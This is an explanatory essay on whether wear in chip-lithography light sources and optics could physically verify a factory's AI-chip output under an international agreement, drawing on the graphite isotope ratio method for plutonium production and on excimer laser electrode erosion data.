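# Wear in lithography light sources as physical evidence of how many chips a factory has made

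## Why anyone would count lithography exposures, and how a scanner makes them

Lithography is the step in chipmaking that prints a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with light. The machine that does this, a scanner, uses a light source that flashes thousands of times a second. The flashes slowly wear out the parts that make and carry the light, eroding electrodes and dulling mirrors. A factory cannot print chips without these flashes, so the wear might serve as physical evidence of how much it has printed. Governments that agreed to limit the specialised chips behind large AI systems could use such evidence to check how many chips the others had made.

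### True machines, false totals

A state could cheat on such an agreement without a secret factory. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, imagines a treaty under which states report their advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to an international body. In Baker's first scenario for secret production, a state declares every machine accurately but under-reports how many chips the machines made, and the Undeclared chips leave the factory without records.

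Baker's other routes to secret production are undeclared machines inside a declared factory and undeclared factories. Both leave something for an inspector to find, such as a hidden room, a construction site visible from orbit or a purchase from one of the few firms that sell the equipment. If a factory falsifies only its production figure, an inspector who walks through the building finds exactly the machines on the list. Baker argues that secret production becomes impossible once a state has reported truthfully on all its sites, machines and output. Output looks like the easiest of these to lie about, since it is only a number in the factory's records.

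The list of machines does little to pin that number down. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC gave all of it to Huawei's Ascend AI chips, SemiAnalysis reckoned, the result would be tens of millions of pieces of AI silicon a year. The same machines can also spend the year on phone processors. A truthful declaration of SMIC's equipment is therefore compatible with almost any AI chip output from zero up to that ceiling. (Counting exposures does not remove this difficulty by itself, since phone processors need light too.)

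Some proposals depend directly on knowing how many chips a factory has made. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), for example, includes inspections to check that a factory makes no more than a permitted maximum. To catch under-reporting, Baker describes putting instruments on the machines or their power supplies, watching the factory's purchases of materials and monitoring its gates for undeclared shipments. Baker offers the scheme as proof that verification could work, "not a policy suggestion", and rates the instruments among its more reliable layers. But all these methods observe production as it happens, so an instrument that inspectors install in 2027 would hold no data on 2026.

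Baker's cost estimate also assumes that inspectors can verify a factory's output without interrupting production, and Baker warns that costs could otherwise be much higher. To fit that assumption, inspectors would have to measure wear without stopping a scanner, for example on parts that technicians had already removed for service.

### The chips that exist before anyone signs

Millions of AI chips would already exist when an agreement on them began. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose locating the chips at an initial date and tracking them from then on. They prefer this to searching for secret data centres, partly because such data centres may be hard to detect and partly because the chip supply chain is narrow. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, make it a separate goal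 of verification to show that no actor has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

If the parties control all new chip production, they need to find the hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) make this point in *How to Catch a GPU* and show how hard that search would be. Satellites can reliably identify a facility with the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, because it needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A facility with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre container and has no distinctive features on the outside.

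Investigators therefore resort to subtracting the chips they can trace from the estimated world total. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million have an identifiable corporate owner. They expect that investigators could also trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But the 20.2 million excludes chips that factories never reported, so tracing owners would not reveal those chips, and a hidden cluster could be larger than the bound.

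The total currently comes from paperwork. *AI Chip Owners*, by the research group Epoch AI, relies on company disclosures and outside analysts' estimates, and mostly starts from the revenue that chip vendors report. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records to estimate national shares, and gives the United States 72 percent of the computing power since 2022 and China about 10 percent. A treaty would bring better access, but to much the same kind of material. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose combining compulsory declarations by owners with several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors, backed by inspections and intelligence. They argue that even classified government programmes will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.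 That is plausible for a government that buys from Nvidia, but much less so for one whose own factory makes the chips and keeps the records, which is where a physical record would be most useful.

Such a record would not help with every missing chip. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Those chips are included in their maker's production figures and go missing only afterwards, so even a perfect count of exposures at the factory would not reveal where they went. Wear in Chinese scanners would also give no evidence of chips made in other countries. According to Epoch AI, many of the main processor dies (single pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) in Huawei's 910C, its most capable AI chip in 2025, reportedly came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The method could therefore test a factory's declared output, but not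 a country's total stock of chips.

The count would have to be accurate enough to detect the number of chips needed for a serious violation. For a cost calculation, Baker assumes that this is 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips running for a year. 100,000 chips is half a percent of a world total of 20.2 million, and it seems unlikely that any wear measurement could give a world total that accurate. A count for a single factory could be less accurate. If the factory has made a million AI chips, 100,000 is a tenth of its output.

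It helps that the record need not go back very far. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months. If growth had always been that steady, chips sold in the last two years would make up 1 − 2^(−24/9), or about 84 percent, of all capacity. Actual growth has been less steady, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also concludes that two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips never wore out.

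The remaining question is whether an inspector could work out a production total years later from wear in a scanner's light source and optics, without trusting the operator's records. Nuclear inspectors have a similar method for estimating how much plutonium a reactor has made, based on isotope changes in trace impurities in its graphite. For a scanner, the inspector would measure how much a part has changed and divide by its wear coefficient, the change per billion pulses of light, to get the number of pulses. Dividing that by the pulses needed for each wafer would give the number of wafers, and multiplying by the good chips on each wafer would give the number of chips. Nobody appears to have published a proposal for this method or a test of it. The evidence on wear comes from engineers who wanted their parts to last longer, and its use for verification is an inference from their work.

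### From a pulse to a finished wafer

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, usually 300 millimetres across in modern factories, on which many chips are made side by side. Before each printing step, the factory coats the wafer with resist, a film that reacts to light. *Lithography principles*, an introduction by ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for advanced scanners, describes the scanner as essentially a projector. Light passes through a mask, also called a reticle, that carries the pattern. The optics shrink the pattern and focus it on the wafer, and the scanner then shifts the wafer and prints another copy beside the first.

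The area that one copy covers is called a field. *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) gives its size as 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. AI chips are large relative to a field. Each of the two main dies in Huawei's 910C is about 665 square millimetres, more than three-quarters of a field, so one exposure prints one die.

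A scanner exposes each field through a narrow slit, moving the mask and the wafer in step until the slit has crossed the whole field. In the most advanced machines, this is because the mirrors are precise enough only over a narrow, arc-shaped strip, according to *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z*. The light source fires a burst of pulses during each sweep and can pause while the wafer moves to the next field. On the newest generation of machines, which ASML calls High-NA, the field is half the usual size, so the same area of wafer takes twice as many sweeps.

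The light a field needs depends on the dose, which is the energy that reaches each square centimetre of wafer. ASML's product page for the *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E*, a scanner that prints 2-nanometre logic chips, gives the machine's speed at a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre. At that dose a full field absorbs about 257 millijoules. Fomenkov and colleagues worked with a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre, a little over half a watt of light at the wafer and 50,000 pulses a second. At those settings a field took about a third of a second, or roughly 16,000 pulses. Today's sources are stronger, so the number of pulses per field has changed.

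The required dose determines how many wafers a factory can expose with a given amount of light. Fomenkov and colleagues note that the finest features tolerate a dose error of only a few percent, so a factory cannot underexpose its wafers to process more of them without producing scrap. It can, however, switch to a more sensitive resist that needs a lower dose, and then the same number of pulses exposes more wafers.

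A wafer makes one wafer pass each time a scanner prints every field on it once. A chip consists of many patterned layers, and between layers the factory etches the wafer, adds material, coats it with fresh resist and sends it back to a scanner. Some layers are too fine for a single exposure, so chipmakers split their patterns over two or even four steps, which is called multiple patterning. A finished wafer has therefore made many wafer passes, spread over several machines, and the wear in any one scanner reflects only the passes made there.

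### Two kinds of light

Advanced factories use two families of scanner, which use different wavelengths and therefore differ in almost everything that wears out. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines get their light from excimer lasers. ASML's *Light and lasers* explains that these lasers drive energy into a mixture of gases that do not normally combine, making atoms pair up briefly and give off ultraviolet light as the pairs fall apart. The most important mixture here, argon and fluorine, produces light of 193 nanometres. The gas sits in the laser chamber, a vessel with electrodes. The laser is a separate unit that feeds its beam into the scanner, where glass lenses shape the beam, carry it through the mask and project the pattern. The most capable DUV machines use immersion lithography, in which a layer of water between the last lens and the wafer sharpens the image.

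Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML makes, use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. No laser produces that light directly. A droplet generator shoots molten tin droplets about 25 micrometres wide into a vacuum vessel at 70 metres a second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one turns it into a plasma that emits the light. This happens 50,000 times a second.

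The layout of an EUV source determines which parts wear most. In the layout described by Fomenkov and colleagues, engineers at ASML and its light-source subsidiary Cymer, a large carbon dioxide laser sits on the floor below the production hall. Its beam enters the vessel through a hole in the centre of a large curved mirror, the collector, then hits the tin and turns it into plasma. The collector faces the plasma at close range and focuses its light through a small opening, the intermediate focus, into the scanner. There a series of mirrors lights the mask, and further mirrors, the projection optics, carry the pattern to the wafer. The scanner uses mirrors instead of glass lenses because nearly all materials absorb EUV light. With ten reflections at 67 percent each, about 2 percent of the light that enters the scanner reaches the wafer. The collector therefore receives far more light per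 wafer than the last projection mirror does, and it is also exposed to flying tin.

A leading-edge chip normally passes through both EUV and DUV scanners. According to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*, chipmakers use EUV for the highly complex foundation layers of their most advanced chips, and the company describes its EUV and immersion machines as complementary. A factory without EUV can still print quite fine features with DUV alone, but each wafer needs more passes. An inspector would have to examine both kinds of machine, or know which kind printed which layers.

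### Parts that leave and parts that stay

Anyone who wants a lifetime total needs to know how long each of these parts stays in the machine. The excimer laser chamber, the droplet generator and the collector are consumable parts, which technicians replace on a schedule or when they are worn. Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*, for example, describes how a used collector is eventually replaced by a clean one. The projection optics, whether DUV lenses or EUV mirrors, can be called resident parts because they normally stay for the life of the scanner.

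"Resident" is a working label based on how the optics are built. According to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, the optical system in its best DUV machines is more than 1.2 metres tall and weighs more than a tonne. Every element in a scanner's optics must also sit within a nanometre of its correct position. Replacing such a system would be closer to rebuilding the scanner than to servicing it, but it is possible, so an inspector could not assume that a machine still has its original optics.

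A worn collector or laser chamber is removed from the machine anyway, so a laboratory can cut it up, but its wear covers only its own time in service. To reach a total, the inspector also needs all its predecessors, or at least a trustworthy count of them, and that count may come from the records in doubt. A lens that has stayed in place since the scanner was new has been exposed to all the light the machine ever sent through it, much as the graphite in a reactor core has been exposed to all the neutrons. However, the lens can't be taken to a laboratory without taking the scanner apart.

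## How reactor graphite records plutonium production

Engineers can remove small samples of a reactor's graphite for laboratory analysis without taking the reactor apart. *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Primer* (Gesh, 2004) describes commercially available machines that enter a fuel channel and cut out a plug about one centimetre wide and two centimetres long. *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2002) reports that operators in the United States and Britain took several hundred samples from working reactors without harming them. The Graphite Isotope Ratio Method (GIRM) uses such plugs to estimate plutonium production.

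### Declarations nobody could check

An inspector of a plutonium reactor has much the same difficulty as an inspector of a chip factory. A visit can confirm the reactor's design, but the same reactor could have had many different operating histories, as *Nuclear Archaeology* (Fetter, 1993) pointed out. A state that wanted to keep a few bombs' worth of plutonium could hide the fuel it had removed and invent a history in which it never refuelled the reactor. Experts can test the ink and fibres of old paper records, but a state could alter computer files without anyone noticing. Fetter therefore proposed looking for physical evidence of past production. The paper called this nuclear archaeology, a name that a 1991 report by the Federation of American Scientists had already used.

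Russia keeps its total plutonium production secret. Wood and colleagues cite the analyst Anatoli Diakov, who estimated it at 125 tonnes in one paper and 150 tonnes in another a few weeks later. The difference is enough for about 3,500 warheads. Since all of Russia's weapons plutonium came from graphite reactors, a method that worked on graphite could in principle be used to estimate all of it.

### Counting neutrons with an impurity

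Uranium fuel releases neutrons as its atoms split. The graphite around the fuel slows these neutrons, making them more likely to split other atoms and keep the reaction going. Uranium-238 atoms in the fuel absorb some of the neutrons and then decay into plutonium-239. Other neutrons pass through the graphite, and a few of those change the atoms they hit. The fluence in the graphite, meaning the number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre over the reactor's life, therefore rises with the total plutonium produced. Operators replace the fuel many times, but the changes in the graphite accumulate throughout the reactor's life.

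Fetter's original idea was to measure long-lived radioactive atoms, such as calcium-41 and nickel-59, that neutrons create in graphite or steel. The amount of calcium-41 depends on both the fluence and how much ordinary calcium the graphite originally contained. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which developed the idea for the US government, found that the original calcium content varied far too much. Reid, Morgan and colleagues (1999) explain in *Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Development Report* that impurities differ between manufacturers, between batches and even within a single block. Wood and colleagues list graphite grades from the American reactors at Hanford whose calcium content ranges from 0.13 to 210 parts per million.

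GIRM avoids the problem by comparing two isotopes of the same element, which are chemically alike but differ in weight. Boron is the simplest case. About a fifth of natural boron is boron-10, which readily absorbs neutrons and turns into lithium. The rest is boron-11, which hardly absorbs them. A block with twice as much boron starts with twice as much of each isotope, so the initial ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 is the same. That ratio falls as the boron-10 absorbs neutrons.

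The arithmetic needs one more quantity, the cross-section σ, which is the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a passing neutron. Each small addition to the fluence Φ removes a fraction σ × dΦ of the boron-10 that remains. The boron-11 stays constant, so the ratio R falls exponentially from its starting value R₀:

R = R₀ × exp(−σΦ), and therefore Φ = ln(R₀/R) / σ.

Gesh applies this method to a graphite sample from BEPO, an early British research reactor. The natural ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 is 0.248, and the laboratory measured 0.0261, so neutrons had destroyed almost nine-tenths of the boron-10. The natural logarithm of 0.248/0.0261 is 2.25. Dividing this by a cross-section of 2,830 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres gives a fluence of 0.8 × 10²¹ neutrons per square centimetre. The published peak value for BEPO is 1 × 10²¹. The hand calculation is a fifth too low because it simplifies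 the range of neutron energies in the core. Gesh's computer model accounts for that range properly and gives about 1 × 10²¹.

The same formula determines how accurately an inspector must measure the ratio R. A one percent error in R produces an error in Φ of one percent divided by σΦ. For the BEPO sample σΦ was 2.25, so the error in Φ would be 0.44 percent. In a reactor that had run only briefly, with a σΦ of 0.1, it would be 10 percent. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt (2021), in *Verifying North Korea’s Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology*, give a general version of this rule, which lets an inspector choose the isotopes that suit a given reactor. A larger cross-section reduces the error but also uses up the isotope faster. Reid and colleagues note that after a few years in a powerful reactor, too little boron-10 remains to measure. For such reactors PNNL turned to titanium,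 whose isotopes change much more slowly.

### From one plug to a whole reactor

A single plug gives the fluence at one spot. To estimate how much plutonium was produced there, analysts build a computer model of one cell of the core, consisting of a fuel rod, the coolant around it and the surrounding graphite. The model calculates how the isotope ratio in the graphite falls as plutonium builds up in the fuel. Analysts can then use the resulting curve to convert a measured ratio directly to grams of plutonium per centimetre of fuel. The estimate for the BEPO sample was about 0.16 grams per centimetre.

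A production reactor can have 2,000 fuel channels, each about six metres long, and analysts cannot sample them all. But fluence changes smoothly from place to place, because neutrons travel a long way between collisions in graphite. It is highest in the middle of the core and falls roughly along a cosine curve to about a quarter of the peak at the edges. Analysts can therefore use regression to fit a smooth three-dimensional function to a modest number of local values, then add it up over all the fuel. *Estimation procedures and error analysis for inferring the total plutonium (Pu) produced* (Heasler, Burr and colleagues, 2006) combines a predicted shape for the particular reactor with more general mathematical shapes, so that the fit does not depend entirely on the prediction.

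Kang (2011), in *Using the Graphite Isotope Ratio Method to Verify the DPRK’s Plutonium-Production Declaration*, ran the whole procedure on a computer model of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Kang took boron ratios at 200 simulated sampling points, converted them to local plutonium and fitted the total. The estimate was 42.84 kilograms, and the model's actual total was 42.39 kilograms. This is good evidence that the fitting loses very little accuracy, but the test could not reveal errors in the chemistry or in the physics used both to simulate the ratios and to convert them to plutonium.

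### One blind test, and some calculations

The full-scale test took place between 1995 and 1997 at Trawsfynydd, a nuclear power station in Wales that was closing down. Sampling a shut-down reactor at Hanford would have cost nearly a million dollars, whereas the 90 samples from Trawsfynydd cost £90,500. The reactor had run at high power for years, so the PNNL team measured titanium-48 and titanium-49. The operator, Nuclear Electric, supplied the core and fuel design and the operating history, but not the plutonium total, so PNNL's *Trawsfynydd Plutonium Estimate* was a blind estimate.

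The team estimated 3.63 tonnes, with a standard error of 5.2 percent. Nuclear Electric's own figure, from its fuel reprocessing records, differed by only 0.3 percent. Some of that agreement was probably luck, because if 5.2 percent was the true standard error, a match that close would happen about one time in twenty. The stated error is a safer guide to the method's accuracy, and the result is well within it. The titanium was so scarce that the team needed special statistical techniques to correct for bias in the measurements.

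A state with something to hide might not cooperate as Nuclear Electric had. Fetter's earlier estimate of about 10 percent accuracy also assumed that the state would hand over details of the reactor's design and operation. But PNNL's calculations suggest that poor information would make the estimate less accurate but still useful. Wood and colleagues report an expected error of 7 percent for about 30 well-placed samples when inspectors know very little, such as the graphite's temperature only to within 400 degrees. With more realistic knowledge of the Russian reactors, the expected error falls to about 2.6 percent.

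Wood and colleagues also calculate that errors of 5 percent on each of Russia's 13 production reactors would leave an error of only 1.4 percent on the total. This holds if the errors are independent, because overestimates at some reactors then tend to offset underestimates at others. They concede that the errors would not be fully independent, because the reactors have similar designs and the laboratories would use similar methods. The same averaging might reduce the error in an estimate for a factory with dozens of scanners. But if inspectors used the same wrong wear coefficient for every scanner, all the estimates would be wrong in the same direction, and including more scanners would not reduce that error.

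More recent work has concentrated on Yongbyon, where North Korea has made plutonium on and off since 1986. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt simulated the reactor using public information about when it ran, and estimated that it had produced 77 kilograms by 2020, give or take 9.9. GIRM is meant to improve estimates like this one, but nobody has taken graphite samples there for it. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt found that boron would work well. A 1 percent error in measuring its isotope ratio would change the estimated total by only 0.6 kilograms, while the same error with two isotopes of samarium would change it by 5.6 kilograms, more than they assume North Korea needs for a weapon.

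Gaps in what inspectors know about a reactor's operation add more error than the measurement does. *Assessing Uncertainty in Plutonium Production Estimates Based on the Isotope Ratio Method* (Jung and Göttsche, 2022) tested how much the estimate depends on these gaps, above all on burnup, the energy that operators extract from fuel before they remove it. Burnup matters because fuel that stays in the reactor longer also burns some of the plutonium it has made. For one hypothetical boron measurement at Yongbyon, the estimate ranged from 57 to 62 kilograms when burnup was well known and from 51 to 62 when it was poorly known. At four kilograms per weapon, those ranges span about one weapon and three weapons. Across the paper's cases, which included a larger heavy-water reactor, relative uncertainty ran from 3.4 to 10 percent. It stayed about the same however much plutonium the reactor had made,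 so the uncertainty in kilograms grew with the total.

With a standard error of 5.2 percent, as at Trawsfynydd, the 95 percent range is about 10 percent either side of the estimate. For a factory that had made a million AI chips, that is 100,000 chips either way, which is the upper end of what Baker assumes for a serious violation. To detect cheating on that scale in a single factory, scanner wear would have to be about as good a record as graphite, and that would be a demanding standard.

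### Damage, and the wrong product

Neutrons also damage a reactor's materials, for instance by knocking atoms out of position. Fetter considered this damage as a record and judged that it tracks fluence less accurately than long-lived isotopes do, but gives no figure for the difference. Isotopes are more accurate because every captured neutron leaves a new nucleus that a laboratory can count, while the effect of a displaced atom depends on the surrounding material and the temperature. Heat can also let atoms move back and undo some of the damage. The wear in a lithography machine is nearly all damage in a broad sense, whether it is electrode erosion, loss of reflectivity or compaction of lens glass, so GIRM's accuracy doesn't show how accurate a record of that wear would be.

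Fetter's other limit is that the fluence may be the same whether a reactor used its spare neutrons to make plutonium from uranium or tritium from lithium. Tritium is a form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion in nuclear weapons. Fetter thought it virtually impossible to tell the two uses apart, and concluded that inspectors could check only whether the declared amounts of plutonium and tritium together fitted the fluence. The problem arises mainly in heavy-water reactors, which the United States used to make both, rather than in graphite reactors.

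Twenty-five years later, *Nuclear Archaeology to Distinguish Plutonium and Tritium Production Modes in Heavy-Water Reactors* (De Troullioud de Lanversin, Göttsche and Glaser, 2018) gave a partial answer. Switching between the two products changes the fuel and targets in the core, which changes the mix of neutron energies. Some isotopes of hafnium and tungsten are especially sensitive to neutrons in the range where the two mixes differ. In one simulation, a state declared 300 days of tritium production but made about 626 kilograms of plutonium instead, and the hafnium ratio was 31 percent lower than inspectors would have expected. In another, the state hid 1,200 days of plutonium production in an 11-year tritium programme, and a tungsten ratio was 21 percent lower than expected. These results come from computer models, so a test on a real reactor might give less clear results.

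The remedy works only because making the other product leaves a different physical trace. A scanner uses the same wavelength of light for every chip it prints, so there is no obvious way to tell from its wear which chips it made.

### Six tests for a rival record

GIRM works because reactor graphite meets several conditions. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt list criteria for choosing isotopes, such as having long half-lives and belonging to the same element. The six tests below, inferred from GIRM's successes and difficulties, broaden these criteria to cover mirrors and laser chambers as well.

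1. The part stays in place. Reid and colleagues rejected control rods and coolant pipes because operators routinely replaced them. Even graphite needs care here. Russian reactors had replaceable graphite sleeves about a centimetre thick inside their fuel channels, so a sample has to come from the permanent block behind them. Evidence that leaves the machine is also easier to hide. Fetter's companion method for enriched uranium examines the depleted uranium left over from enrichment, and its most serious weakness is that a state may not present all of it. (The sheer bulk helps: to conceal a tenth of American production of highly enriched uranium, the United States would have had to hide 100,000 tons.)

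2. The change only accumulates. A transmuted nucleus does not revert when the reactor stops, and stable isotopes keep their ratio for as long as the graphite exists. Accumulation can still come to an end. One of the samarium ratios at Yongbyon climbs quickly and then levels off, because neutrons begin to destroy samarium-149 as fast as they create it. After that point it gives no information about further production.

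3. The starting state is known. For GIRM, nature provides it. Inspectors can also provide it themselves, as in a proposal for monitor tags, small pieces with a chosen mix of isotopes that they would place in a reactor and collect a year or more later. A manufactured part such as a mirror has no natural starting point, so someone must have measured it when it was new, or kept an unused one for comparison.

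4. One cause produces the change. Gesh calls GIRM resistant to tampering because only neutrons can shift the ratios it uses. Foreign material can still confuse a sample. Reid and colleagues irradiated ten pieces of graphite to test uranium as an indicator and had to set two results aside as contaminated. They traced uranium in their unused graphite to work in buildings near the store, and mechanical cleaning did not remove it. Wood and colleagues warn that cooling water leaking into a core could bring in fresh impurities with natural ratios and "reset the meter". Measuring several ratios at once is the best defence, since a cheat would have to falsify all of them consistently.

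5. The coefficient is a constant of nature. Every boron-10 nucleus responds to a neutron of given energy in the same way, in any country, and an inspector can look up the value. Its average over a real core depends on temperature and design, but these are things that a model can calculate. A wear coefficient has no such universal value. It would have to come from tests on the same type of part under similar conditions, and the manufacturer or the operator may be the only one with the data.

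6. The total maps onto the product. In a graphite reactor that made only plutonium, physics ties the fluence closely to the output, and the main later loss is small: chemical separation recovers roughly 95 to 99 percent of the plutonium. In a chip factory the link is looser, because the factory chooses the dose and the number of wafer passes and has some influence over the share of chips that work.

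## Pulse-rated chambers in excimer lasers

Makers of excimer lasers for DUV scanners rate the laser chamber by the number of pulses it should last, so a worn chamber is an obvious place to look for a count of past exposures. Most of the published evidence comes from two manufacturers, Cymer in San Diego and Gigaphoton in Japan, whose engineers studied wear to reduce it.

### How the laser makes a pulse

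The chamber holds two long electrodes that face each other. *Discharge laser having electrodes with sputter cavities and discharge peaks* (Morton, Bor and Onkels, 2003), a Cymer patent, describes electrodes about 50 centimetres long and 2 centimetres apart. The gas between them is nearly all neon, with about 1 percent krypton and 0.1 percent fluorine. Lasers for 193-nanometre light use argon instead of krypton.

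For each pulse, a power supply charges a capacitor, and a chain of switches and more capacitors compresses the charge into a short burst of about 15,000 volts across the gap. Current flows through the gas for about 30 nanoseconds, making the argon and fluorine pair up and emit light. A fan must then clear the used gas from the gap before the next pulse. Very little of the energy becomes light. In the krypton version, each discharge puts about 2.5 joules into the gas, and about 10 millijoules come out as a laser pulse.

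The raw light covers too wide a range of wavelengths for a scanner, because lenses focus different wavelengths at different distances. A line-narrowing module at one end of the chamber removes most of that range. Its prisms widen the beam, and its grating, a finely grooved mirror, sends only a narrow band back through the gas, where the discharge amplifies it. A partly reflecting mirror at the other end lets some of the light out.

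Narrowing the range of wavelengths reduces a laser's power, so modern lithography lasers use two chambers. The first makes a weak pulse with a precise wavelength, and the second amplifies it. *XLA 300* (Trintchouk, Ishihara and colleagues, 2006) presented a two-chamber Cymer laser that fired up to 6,000 times a second, the first production source at 193 nanometres to do so. Both chambers discharge for every pulse, so the laser contains two sets of electrodes worn by the same exposures, unless technicians replaced the chambers at different times.

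### Erosion, fluorine and dust

Electrode erosion usually ends the life of such a laser, according to *Extendable electrode for gas discharge laser*, another Cymer patent. During each discharge, ions strike the metal and knock atoms loose, a process called sputtering. Some of the atoms return to the surface, but the moving gas carries many away. Morton and colleagues found that the anode, the grounded electrode, erodes about four times as fast as the cathode opposite it. They estimated that the anode loses a layer of atoms every 2,250 pulses, or about one layer a second at 2,000 pulses a second.

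Fluorine attacks the metal as well. For *Corrosion behaviors of the copper alloy electrodes in ArF excimer laser operation* (2018), Guo, Ding and colleagues ran an ArF laser at 100 pulses a second for a few months and then examined its electrodes under microscopes. A cracked crust of metal fluorides, 10 to 15 micrometres thick and nearly half fluorine by weight, covered most of the anode's discharge surface. The metal underneath had holes to a depth of 60 or 70 micrometres. The cathode had little fluoride, but argon ions had pitted its surface and zinc had evaporated from the brass.

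The crust makes erosion uneven. According to Morton and colleagues, the metal under it largely stops eroding, while the bare areas erode faster as they shrink. Near the end of an electrode's life, the crust sometimes covers 50 to 80 percent or more of the discharge surface.

Pieces of crust also break off and drift around the chamber. Guo and colleagues found flakes up to tens of micrometres across on a window in the path of the laser beam. The light also damages these calcium fluoride windows. Rokitski, Rafac and colleagues, engineers at Cymer, describe clusters of calcium forming inside the crystal and the surface turning into calcium carbonate. They consider the risk much higher inside the laser than in the scanner's optics, because the beam inside the laser is smaller and its pulses are shorter and more intense. The line-narrowing module also ages. If its prisms are silica glass, the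 light can compact them, which distorts the beam and widens its range of wavelengths.

### What the controls hide

Little of this wear shows in the beam. *Billion-level durable ArF excimer laser with highly stable energy* (Wakabayashi, Enami and colleagues, 1999) describes the first durability test to run an ArF laser for 2 billion pulses. The energy the laser delivered stayed stable to within 0.6 percent, so an inspector who measured only the light would have learned almost nothing about the laser's age.

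The control system keeps the output steady by changing the conditions inside the chamber, which are more informative than the output. A Gigaphoton patent application, *Training data creation method, machine learning method, consumable management device* (2023), describes the usual sequence. Discharges use up fluorine and create impurity gases, which weaken the pulses. (Guo and colleagues cite a finding that 10 parts per million of hydrogen fluoride can reduce an ArF laser's energy by a tenth.) The controller injects fresh fluorine, exchanges part of the gas and raises the voltage until the pulse energy is back on target. If the voltage reaches the end of its range, the controller raises the gas pressure. When that no longer works either, the laser must stop for a complete change of gas.

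Fresh gas removes the impurities but doesn't restore the electrodes. The pressure the laser needs just after a complete refill therefore gradually rises, and the chamber's life ends when that pressure reaches the permitted maximum.

An inspector could use this by refilling the gas, running the laser at a standard pulse energy and measuring the voltage and pressure. This physical test would not require opening the chamber, but it would be coarse. The readings vary so much that the Gigaphoton application suggests averaging them over a period such as a week. In one of its examples, the permitted maximum is 19,000 volts, and any voltage below 17,500 counts as no evidence of ageing.

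Gas consumption is a weaker clue, because it depends on the laser's equipment. Morton and colleagues described changing the gas every three or four days. By the end of 2011, Gigaphoton was offering a gas management system that it said made routine gas changes unnecessary (Gigaphoton, 2011).

### From 2 billion pulses to 70 billion

Chamber life has grown more than tenfold since 1998, when Cymer raised the expected life of the chamber in its ELS-5010 laser from 3 to 5 billion pulses (Photonics Online, 1998). *High rep-rate laser with improved electrodes* (Morton, Dyer et al., 2002) described electrodes meant to last at least 12 billion discharges. In 2011 Gigaphoton announced a chamber, which it called recycled, with a life of 60 billion pulses, 50% longer than that of a conventional one. *Next-generation ArF laser technologies for multiple-patterning immersion lithography supporting leading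 edge processes* (2018) reported that new electrodes raised chamber life from 60 to 70 billion pulses, and that a new optical design raised the life of the line-narrowing module from 60 to 110 billion.

Cymer's figures from the same period look lower, partly because they measure the interval between services instead. Cymer (2017) announced that it was extending this interval from 30 to 40 billion pulses. At each service, technicians replace several parts together so that production stops only once, and some of those parts may still have been usable.

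Recent pulse ratings are harder to find. Cymer (2020) said that its fifth-generation chamber let high-volume factories run for about a year between scheduled services, but did not give a number of pulses. Gigaphoton's product page for its current immersion laser, *GT80A*, lists 6,750 pulses a second but no chamber life. Neither company appears to have published a new pulse rating in 2025 or 2026.

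In its 2017 announcement, Cymer also equated 30 billion pulses with seven to eight months in a high-volume factory. Seven and a half months is about 19.7 million seconds, so the average is about 1,500 pulses a second, a quarter of the maximum for a 6,000-pulse-per-second laser. The average is lower because the laser pauses between fields and between wafers, and does not always fire at full speed. At the same pace, the yearly service interval of 2020 would be about 48 billion pulses.

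Because the average is so far below the maximum, a chamber's installation date is a poor guide to its use. Over the same seven and a half months, a laser firing constantly at full speed would reach 118 billion pulses, while one in a half-idle factory might reach 15 billion. According to the Gigaphoton application, lasers also tend to be used more heavily for memory chips than for logic chips. AI processors are logic chips, so Cymer's pace could be too high for a factory that makes them.

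### A rating, a counter and a worn electrode

All these ratings are forecasts for a type of chamber, and a manufacturer can revise them without changing the hardware. Cymer's 1998 figures came with new warranties that applied immediately to 5000 Series lasers already in factories, although the electrodes in those lasers had not changed. Factories also depart from the ratings. Cymer later reported more than 400 upgrades to a longer-lasting chamber and optics, and said that most of the upgraded lasers were exceeding their target interval. Technicians can also replace a chamber early. So an inspector who found ten used chambers, each rated for 40 billion pulses, could not conclude that the factory's lasers had fired 400 billion pulses.

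The laser's control system records the number of pulses. *Maintenance strategy control system and monitoring method for gas discharge lasers* (Das and Stephenson, 1997) describes how Cymer's software used such data to predict how long each part had left. A count that hasn't been tampered with is far more accurate than any measurement of wear could be. But the count is stored in a computer, and a factory that falsifies its production records could falsify it as well.

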